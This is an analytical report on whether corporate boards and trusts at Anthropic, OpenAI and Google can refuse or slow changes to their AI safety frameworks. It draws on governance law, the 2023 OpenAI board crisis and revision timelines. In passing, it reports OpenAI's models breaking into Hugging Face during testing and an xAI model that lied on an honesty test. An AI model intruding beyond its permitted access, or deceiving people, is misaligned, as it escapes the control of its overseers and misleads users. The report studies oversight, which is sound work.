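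The Midas Project's complaint treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that bound OpenAI under SB 53. Three months later, OpenAI published the FGF to serve as that document. Anyone making a similar complaint today would have to show that OpenAI had broken the FGF, or persuade a court that the Preparedness Framework still had legal force.

Prosecutors have since relied on broader laws. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, State attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company in August that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment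 without proper oversight. Those claims concern how OpenAI ran its tests, so California could win without a court deciding who may change a safety framework or what reasons they must give.

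## Could a board or trust refuse a change that management wants?

Anthropic's board could refuse an amendment by voting against it, and the old text would stay in force. OpenAI's board can reverse an amendment, but only after leadership has adopted it. Anthropic's Trust and Google's councils have no stated right to refuse or reverse one. Even a body with the legal right to refuse can do so effectively only if its members hear of the change in time, understand it, are free to oppose management, and can withstand the reaction of staff, investors and founders.

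| Condition | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI's board and SSC | Google's councils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hears of the change in time | Yes, because it must vote | Probably, but with no minimum notice | Not guaranteed | Unclear |
| Can understand it | Outside directors rely heavily on management | Broad right to information, few AI specialists | Yes, with two AI researchers on the SSC | Yes |
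| Does not depend on management | Partly | Mostly | Disputed | No |
| Has the right to refuse | Yes | No | Board can reverse; SSC veto over amendments unproven | None stated |
| Can survive the reaction | Untested | Untested | An earlier board could not | Untested |

### Notice and understanding

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, its board had full legal control of the company but learned of the launch only afterwards, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). A board could easily miss a new sentence in a policy document in the same way.

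Anthropic's directors will hear of any amendment to the RSP because it needs their vote, though management could send them the draft the night before. The trustees may have to ask whether a change is planned. The lawyers who helped design the Trust wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that trustees have a broad power to request information. Anthropic may withhold it for certain reasons, such as to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable effort. This power is most useful to a trustee who already suspects that a draft exists. The Trust's right to five days' notice of certain major transactions is unlikely to cover the RSP, since Fried and Reiter note that it does not cover even a change to the company's public benefit purpose.

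Members then have to work out what the new wording changes. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic added one comparison to its test for automated research. This could double the rate of progress needed to meet the threshold, but a director would have had to work through an example to see that.

Two of the Trust's original trustees, Jason Matheny of RAND and Paul Christiano, knew AI safety well, but both had left by the end of April 2024. In January 2026, a month before the board voted on version 3.0, the Trust had only three members, none of them an AI researcher. When Anthropic announced the newest, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the Trust's chair praised his background in law, governance and international affairs. Those skills are more useful for judging a company's promises than for judging a threshold. Christopher Stubbs, who trained as a physicist, has since joined the Trust.

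Christiano now sits on OpenAI's SSC with Zico Kolter, so OpenAI's committee has more technical expertise than Anthropic's Trust. Google's councils probably have the most, since some of their leaders work on AI safety every day. Anthropic's outside directors come mainly from other industries. Dario Amodei is the colleague best able to explain an amendment to them, but he also helps propose it.

### Who depends on management

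According to Fried and Reiter, the four Trust-elected directors who became a board majority in April 2026 were Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan, Jay Kreps and Daniela Amodei. Daniela Amodei is also Anthropic's president, so the Trust's majority included a member of management. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Chris Liddell and Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist at Spark Capital.

Five of those seven directors did not work for Anthropic, and any four of the five could have defeated an amendment. The Trust's three outsiders would have needed the vote of either Liddell, whom the common stockholders had elected, or Razavi, whose firm had invested in the company. The board's makeup also affects how to read the unanimous vote on version 3.0, because if Daniela Amodei already held a Trust seat that February, the Trust's half of the board could have blocked the rewrite only with her vote.

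The trustees themselves are more independent, though they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before appointing a new trustee.

Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who wrote the study with Idan Reiter, is sceptical about the independence of OpenAI's directors. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Altman selected the board himself, and Fried expects its members to do nothing "crazy" in the near term. Fried worries more about their successors, because such an arrangement has to work for decades. Christiano joined the board after that interview. His public warnings about OpenAI's approach suggest that he would not simply defer to Altman, but he is only one director.

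At Google, the known councils consist largely of executives, who would be opposing their own superiors.

### Is Anthropic's Trust powerless?

Zach Stein-Perlman, the Trust's best-known critic, wrote about AI companies' safety practices on his blog AI Lab Watch. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (May 2024), he argued that the public had no reason to think the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic had not published the Trust Agreement or the size of that majority. Stein-Perlman saw little harm in publishing the key terms unless they were weak. He added that stockholders might never need to use their power, because the threat alone could deter the trustees from opposing them.

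Stein-Perlman also complained that the Trust was slow to use its rights. It was due to elect a director in autumn 2023, but by May 2024 Anthropic had not said whether the Trust had done so. The company announced the election of Jay Kreps soon after Stein-Perlman's post appeared. One commenter suspected that the appointment was late and that Anthropic had announced it to limit the embarrassment. Stein-Perlman thought the timing was probably a coincidence.

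By his account, the delays continued after the Trust gained the right to elect three of five directors in November 2024, and its directors did not become a majority for another 17 months. He had also understood that the Trust would eventually replace Daniela Amodei on the board, but in 2026 she held one of the Trust's seats.

Stein-Perlman himself supplied some of the replies to his argument after obtaining Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware a month later. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* he reported that changing the Trust's rights in the charter required at least 75% of the board as well as a stockholder vote. On a board of seven, that meant six directors, so at least three of the four whom the Trust had elected in April 2026 would have had to agree. He had also worried about a clause that lets the company and some long-standing stockholders enforce the Trust's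 terms. Someone independent told him that this was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. But the charter did not show what stockholders could do through the Trust Agreement, which he still had not seen.

Another reader doubted that Amazon and Google would put billions into a company whose trustees could make it pause for months. Someone else replied that investors often accept some chance of losing everything, and might have thought a pause unlikely. That reply seems right, so outsiders can infer little about the Trust's strength from the investments. Amazon and Google also turned out to hold stock that normally carries no vote.

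Fried and Reiter see the stockholders' power as a strength. They call it a "kill switch" and think it makes trustees avoid unreasonable demands. They doubt that investors would use it when humanity was really in danger, because the public and governments might react badly. But they accept that the kill switch could lead the trustees to do too little.

An amendment is a difficult case for this theory. The danger from a looser threshold is usually remote and open to dispute, so stockholders could easily call trustees who opposed the change unreasonable.

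Stockholders could also limit the Trust's directors through the board's voting rules. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter examined, some board decisions needed the support of either a director chosen by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of the board. Four of seven directors make up only 57%. These decisions were listed in an unpublished agreement with investors, and the list might have been broad enough that the Trust's directors could do little alone. This limit matters less for a refusal, because directors who want to keep the existing text only have to stop a change.

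The Trust has grown stronger in some ways since Stein-Perlman wrote, filling its seats, recruiting more trustees and gaining powers over outside reviews. But its majority weakened within months, because the share offering gave a board committee a say over the seventh seat. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis warned that trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority".

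The power to overrule the Trust may also have moved from investors to the company's founders and employees. If thezvi is right that these two groups can together overrule the Trust, the trustees now have most to fear from the company's own leaders. They would then be discouraged from opposing the founders, rather than from costing investors money. That would make it harder for them to refuse an amendment, since refusing one would usually mean opposing the founders.

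The trustees choose directors and can veto some risk reports, but they have little power over amendments. Although they can argue against a change and replace three directors, they cannot block it unless at least one other director sides with them or abstains.

### What directors owe in a public benefit corporation

Delaware law requires directors of public benefit corporations such as Anthropic and OpenAI Group to balance the company's stated public benefit, stockholders' returns and the interests of other people the company affects. Anthropic's stated benefit is very broad. It was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in 2021 and became humanity's long-term benefit in later charters (Willison, 2026).

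Delaware law does not specify how much weight a board should give each interest, so it protects a board that wants to refuse an amendment but puts little pressure on a reluctant board to do so.

Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth, so in Gadinis's view the directors had to accept even if they thought he would be a bad owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern. But amending a framework is an everyday policy decision, not a sale of the company, and courts give directors of ordinary companies wide discretion over such decisions. Alphabet's directors could therefore probably defend a refusal too, as a way of protecting the company from lawsuits and lost trust.

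Judges seldom second-guess how directors balance competing interests. Under Delaware's statute, directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. A judge therefore has to decide only whether the directors considered a threshold for biological weapons properly and reached a defensible answer, not whether the threshold is in the right place. There is also little precedent, because few public benefit corporations have sold shares to the public, and Anthropic and OpenAI are much larger than any other public benefit corporation.

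Only stockholders can sue over the balance. They need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported for Anthropic, $2 million is just over a millionth of the company. Many investors could therefore bring a case, but they would struggle to win it. Members of the public cannot sue on this basis, even though the public benefit is meant to serve them, because directors do not owe them a duty.

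OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty, since they must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions. Delaware and California can enforce the terms they negotiated, but Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have enough will, resources or political influence to enforce them well. Fried also told Fortune that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax the agreement when the company's structure got in the way of a share offering.

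### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors told Sam Altman in a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. News reports also described personal tensions among the directors and concern that he was commercialising AI too quickly.

The directors had an unusually strong legal position. They controlled the business through its nonprofit parent, and their obligation was to the mission. No investor could remove them, and they apparently owned little or no equity. Fried and Reiter recount that chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told the board it could not have a duty to let the company die, and one director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

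Microsoft, which held 49% of the operating company, had learned of the decision only minutes before the announcement. Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. On 19 November the directors appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's former board chair, would join it, along with colleagues, to lead a new research team. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman.

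Altman was back within five days, and only one of the directors who had removed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* points out that the employees held equity in a company worth more than $80 billion, so they had financial reasons to want him back in addition to personal loyalty.

The directors lost because almost all their staff could leave together and continue the same work elsewhere. A board that refuses an amendment could face a similar threat if the refusal stopped a major training run or damaged a planned sale of shares. Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI's current directors to remember this. They add that engineers could take an abandoned project to another company, and that rivals have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would now benefit the public less.

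But OpenAI did not have a safety framework to amend in November 2023. The directors dismissed a popular leader with almost no warning and gave a vague explanation. Refusing an amendment would leave everyone in their jobs and the existing rules in place, and the board could explain its reasons. Few employees would resign over the wording of a threshold. At a company that has recruited people by stressing safety, some employees might even support the board.

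OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework a month later. TechFinitive's *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework means board can veto CEO Sam Altman* focused on the board's power to overrule management. The framework gave the new board an explicit right to reverse safety decisions just after the previous board had failed to enforce a much larger decision of its own.

Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, its general counsel, told them it could not. He argued that directors elected by the Trust also owe duties to stockholders, so they probably could not take such a drastic step.

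Israel probably overstated the legal limit. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to consider stockholders but don't have to put them first, so a Trust-backed majority could in principle have dismissed a chief executive for the sake of the mission. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quotes Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic consulted while designing the Trust, as saying that a crisis like OpenAI's was possible at Anthropic. Still, Israel's assurance shows that Anthropic wanted investors to see the Trust as too weak to cause a crisis, while it presented the Trust to the public as a safeguard.

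### How owners can get around a refusal

The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's is a longer-running test. Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to a board controlled by independent directors, who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In 2021 the board announced, despite Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel.

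Unilever responded in 2022 by giving the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business, and the new owner imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct, leaving only two company appointees on the board. The former directors have challenged the changes in court.

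The owner achieved its aim by another route, without the board's agreement, and then replaced the people who had refused. An AI company's management could similarly get around its board by granting an exception, reinterpreting the framework's text or moving a rule into another document. It could also wait for a more agreeable board.

Fried and Reiter conclude that powerful mission guardians can harm investors and defeat their own purpose. They base this on only three companies, one of which has not had such a crisis. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. A boycott over a foreign conflict is very different from a disagreement about whether a model can help make a weapon, and the case is better evidence of how owners respond to a refusal than of whether refusals are wise.

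### What research on boards has found

Most figures on boards and AI concern companies that use the technology. State of AI's *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era* cites a 2025 survey in which 27% of boards had written AI governance into a committee's charter, and a separate review in which 32% of S&P 500 companies disclosed some board oversight of AI in 2024. These figures count formal responsibilities, so they don't show whether a committee has ever changed a decision.

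Studies of boards in other industries are more useful. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5% of the issues they discussed, and on 99% of issues they were shown just one option. But they asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues.

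Eleven partly state-owned companies are a small and unusual sample. But if Anthropic's board opposed management at the same rate, and each decision were independent, there would be about an 82% chance that it opposed none of the eight RSP revisions. Outsiders would therefore probably see few refusals even from a diligent board. The board would more often influence management by asking questions or requesting more evidence, and only the minutes would show this.

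Some evidence also suggests that independent committees affect what companies do. *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (Klein, 2002) compared 692 yearly observations of American companies and found fewer signs that management had manipulated reported earnings at those with more independent audit committees. This correlation may arise because honest companies are more willing to appoint independent directors. The pattern was strongest when outsiders made up a minority of the committee, which suggests the largest benefit may come from giving outsiders a majority.

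An audit committee can compare management's figures with detailed accounting rules, and an outside auditor checks the accounts every year. A safety committee reviewing a danger threshold has no comparable standard and often depends on the company's own tests. In an article on AI and corporate governance, Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, stresses that outside regulation remains important. Regulation could give directors a minimum standard to cite when they refuse a framework amendment, so they would not have to rely on their own judgement against management's.

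## Has approval visibly slowed or altered any revision?

No board, trust or council at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google is publicly known to have stopped, delayed or rewritten a change to a safety framework. Anthropic has adopted eight revisions, Google three and OpenAI one. These counts leave out any drafts that were refused, and Anthropic's changelog would not show them either.

### What would count as evidence

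The best evidence would be minutes or an attendee's account confirming that the approving body rejected a draft. Such a rejection would show that the body was willing to refuse and that management accepted the refusal. A trustee's published explanation of why she opposed an amendment would be nearly as good, because it would show that members examine drafts, even if the amendment passed.

A company might also credit a clause to the approving body, for example by saying in its changelog that the directors asked for a stricter threshold. This is easier to doubt, because the company chooses whom to credit and may want its overseers to look active. A delay is even weaker evidence unless someone records when the draft reached the body and why it waited there, since drafts run late for many reasons. The weakest evidence would be a difference between the announced text and the adopted text, because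 management could have made the change after complaints from staff or the press.

| Evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected draft | None public | None public | None public |
| Published dissent | None public; the only reported vote was unanimous | None public | None public |
| Clause credited to the body | None; readers get credit for two clarifications | None | None; outside experts get general credit |
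| Documented delay | About a year of work on version 3.0, cause unknown | Second rewrite still unpublished after three months, cause unknown | None public |
| Text changed after announcement | No public draft to compare | Rewrite announced without a text | No public draft to compare |

Anthropic comes closest to crediting someone inside the company with a change. In the changelog for version 3.4, it attributes the new test for automated research to "further issues that have come up in discussion". A director, a trustee or any member of staff could have raised those issues.

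The amendment clause in the same document commits Anthropic to recording "the differences from the prior draft" in the changelog. "Draft" apparently means "version" here, because each entry compares the new version with the last published one, as do the marked-up copies that Anthropic posts for some revisions. Outsiders therefore can't use these records to follow a draft on its way to adoption, which the clause, read literally, would allow.

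In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was reviewing the Hugging Face break-in with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". Four weeks later, it announced the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework without mentioning the committee. The omission is only mild evidence that the committee had no prominent part in the rewrite at that stage, because companies have more reason to advertise oversight after a security incident than before a policy revision.

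Google's silence about whether reviewers changed its framework is less informative than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Google does not name the bodies that review the framework, so it would be unlikely to credit one of them with a specific change.

### Days between versions

Any delay caused by approval might be visible in the gaps between versions. The dates for the RSP come from its changelog, and Google DeepMind lists those for the FSF. For OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (PF), Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives only the month of the first version, so the interval between its first and second versions is a range. The second version appeared on 15 April 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

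| Version | Date | Days since previous version |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – |
| RSP 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 |
| RSP 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 |
| RSP 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 |
| RSP 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 |
| RSP 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 |
| RSP 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 |
| RSP 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 |
| RSP 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 |
| FSF 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – |
| FSF 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 263 |
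| FSF 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 230 |
| FSF 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 207 |
| PF 1 | December 2023 | – |
| PF 2 | 15 April 2025 | 471 to 501 |
| PF rewrite | Not out by 18 November 2026 | At least 582 |

These figures cannot measure how long approval delayed a revision, because the date on which management first proposed each draft is not public. The table would show the same 200-day gap between versions whether a board argued over the draft for 190 days or approved it in an afternoon.

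Work on a revision can also begin before the previous version is out. Version 3.0 of the RSP appeared 286 days after version 2.2, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, had been pressing for the change inside Anthropic since February 2025, about a year before it took effect. Anthropic issued two smaller revisions in the meantime. Karnofsky found the process long and laborious and would have liked less friction.

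This is the best evidence of delay at any of the three companies. The rewrite was delayed for much of a year, and the board may have contributed. But Karnofsky also had to persuade colleagues, and Anthropic had to prepare the first Risk Report and the safety roadmap that accompanied the new policy. Nobody has publicly attributed any of the delay to the directors or the Trust.

Anthropic says version 3.1 corrects two unclear passages that readers pointed out after the release of version 3.0. The company must therefore have drafted the corrections, consulted the trustees and obtained the board's approval within 37 days of that release. This suggests that approval can be fairly quick when the change is small and management presents it as a clarification.

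OpenAI's rewrite is the only revision with a public date from before its adoption. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was already rewriting the framework, so the work had taken at least 92 days by 18 November. A slow committee could explain the length of time, and so could the two months of incidents and pauses that followed the announcement.

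### Did the strictest clause make a difference?

Anthropic is the only one of the three with a clear rule that its board must approve every amendment. It has revised its framework most often. From the first version to the latest, it published a revision every 128 days on average, compared with every 233 days at Google. OpenAI took more than 15 months to produce its only revision.

The table is weak evidence that a board veto does nothing to slow a company down, because Anthropic gives a new version number to changes as small as one footnote. Its two large rewrites, versions 2.0 and 3.0, came after intervals of 392 and 497 days, which is close to OpenAI's pace. OpenAI also keeps the test scores that mark a dangerous model outside its framework, so it can adjust them without the change appearing in the table.

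Anthropic did not clearly loosen its framework less than the others, either. Seven of its eight revisions loosened something, as did all three of Google's and the only one of OpenAI's. Anthropic also made the largest single deletion when it dropped its commitment to pause. But it had more to delete, and a company that never firmly promised to pause had no such promise to drop. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls the RSP the strongest safety commitment that any frontier developer had made.

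Three companies are too few to show whether the clause matters. If it had no effect and one company had received it at random, that company would still be the most frequent reviser one time in three. Even a very wide gap between the companies would not lower that probability, and researchers usually look for a probability below one in twenty.

Counting revisions instead of companies doesn't solve the problem, because the twelve revisions are not independent. Eight come from one company, and versions 3.1 and 3.4 of the RSP both reword a threshold that version 3.0 introduced. Comparing each company with its own past doesn't work well either. Anthropic's board has had to approve changes from the beginning, so there is no period without the rule to compare against. Google has made one revision since it added its review clause, and OpenAI has made none under the rules it adopted in 2025.

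The companies also differ in more than their approval clauses, and several pressures can act on one revision at once. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that version 3.0 followed a pressure campaign by the Pentagon. It also noted that Anthropic had raised $30 billion that month at a $380 billion valuation, and that Anthropic itself blamed competition for the change. Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for a year, so the events of February 2026 probably did not start it, though they may have affected its timing.

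### Four explanations for the silence

Approval may be a formality, with directors adopting management's drafts almost unchanged and soon after receiving them, even when much is at stake. The unanimous vote to drop the pause commitment is consistent with this, as is the pace of spring 2026, when Anthropic released three versions in 54 days. A board that met quarterly would have had to approve at least one of them between meetings, or two at once. But short amendments need little debate, so a conscientious board could have kept up.

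Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Anthropic did discard its central commitment, but not easily, since it took a year of internal effort. The resistance may have come entirely from staff, in which case the board's vote could still have been a formality.

Alternatively, the company may settle objections before a draft reaches the board. In that case, we would expect long preparation, several abandoned drafts and early conversations with directors or trustees, followed by a smooth vote. Version 3.0 had long preparation and a smooth vote, and Karnofsky collected private feedback on previews of it. At Google, the heads of two internal councils helped produce version 2.0 of the framework, so they could have dealt with their objections as they went.

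Management may also avoid proposing changes it expects the board to reject. The veto would then have an effect without being used, and the evidence would be inside the company, in ideas that executives dropped with the board's reaction in mind. Management would also be likely to propose bolder changes at companies where the approver is weak. Version 3.0 is the main evidence against a strong form of this idea, because management proposed deleting the policy's most important promise and got approval. Fear of the board may still have protected smaller promises. Anthropic's revisions were much milder than version 3.0 after directors elected by the Trust became a majority in April 2026, but by then the company had already removed its most demanding commitment.

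Finally, directors may disagree privately. If so, their objections should eventually appear in court documents or in interviews with former directors. A director might also resign without giving a reason. The fight over Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 became public within days, but it involved the chief executive's job and nearly the whole staff. Five directors arguing about a biological weapons threshold could more easily keep their disagreement private. OpenAI named the SSC during the Hugging Face review, which is slight evidence against a general habit of secrecy, although naming a committee reveals much less than publishing its objections.

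All four explanations predict the same empty public record, so a longer period without disclosures would not help distinguish them. Different explanations may also apply to different revisions. Approval could have been a formality for the correction of two unclear passages, while version 3.0 could have gone through months of argument before the directors voted.

### What outside trackers have found

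Several outside organisations track the frameworks through published texts and company statements. They can therefore spot weakened wording, but they can't see proposed wording that was rejected before publication.

METR first compared the policies in August 2024 and has updated its comparison as companies revised them. The comparison shows which promises developers have in common. But it mainly describes what the policies contain, so METR's entry for a clause could be the same whether a board contested it or approved it with little scrutiny.

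The Midas Project tracks changes to safety policies and breaches of them on a dashboard called Watchtower. According to Gallagher, it has found a consistent pattern of commitments giving way when they conflict with releasing a model. Some of her cases involve no amendment. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI read the safeguards as depending on whether the model could act alone for long periods, which OpenAI admits it has no robust way to test.

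xAI, another frontier developer, went further. Its framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. A company that reads its rules this freely has little need to amend them, which is another reason not to treat a small number of revisions as a sign of firm commitments.

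A case at Google is more relevant to amendments. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Version 3.0 of Google's framework, then in force, called for reassessing materially improved models. When the Midas Project asked about this, a spokesperson said the new mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects the updated mode had been running on that model.

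On 17 April, 64 days after the Deep Think release, Google published version 3.1, which narrowed that duty to improvements that might undermine its earlier reasoning. This was close to the spokesperson's position in February. The dispute may not have caused the edit, which Google could have been planning for months. But a reviewer who knew about the dispute should have asked whether the new wording was meant to end such complaints, and there is no public sign that anyone did.

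Google's changelog leaves out this edit, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's leave out some of the promises those companies dropped. Each company published the new text, so a careful reader could find the changes. Directors who relied on a similar summary from management could have approved these edits without noticing them.

Observers disagree about whether revisions are strengthening or weakening the frameworks. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* says frontier companies are "progressively weakening safety commitments as profit incentives grow". It adds that none of the three companies has a robust commitment against releasing a model it considers highly dangerous. That is a fair description of their rules on pausing, though Google and OpenAI still have release conditions that look fairly strict on paper. The GovAI researcher who reviewed version 3.1 of Google's framework judged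 it a meaningful improvement overall, despite its thin section on governance. Fortune found experts similarly divided over OpenAI's 2025 revision, with several praising the company for publishing it at all. These judgments depend largely on whether a critic gives more weight to new safeguards or to the loss of a firm limit.

Gallagher concludes that the current laws do nothing to stop a company from weakening a commitment when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's approval clause is something of a barrier, but the company wrote it and its board could amend it. Gallagher compares the frameworks with financial accounting in the United States, where a separate nonprofit writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision and a company's directors cannot change them.
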